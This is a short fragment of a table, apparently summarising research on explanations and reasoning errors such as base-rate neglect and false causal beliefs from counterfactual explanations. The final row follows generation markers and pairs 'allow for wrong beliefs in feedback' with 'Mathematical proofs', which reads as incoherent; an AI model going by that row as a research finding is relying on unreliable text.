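| Explain why errors happen | A cause for false alarms reduces base-rate neglect | Counterfactual explanations create false causal beliefs, and a warning reduces them |
| Do the arithmetic | Fewer people ignore the less likely model | None |
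| Allow for wrong beliefs in feedback | Mathematical proofs | None |
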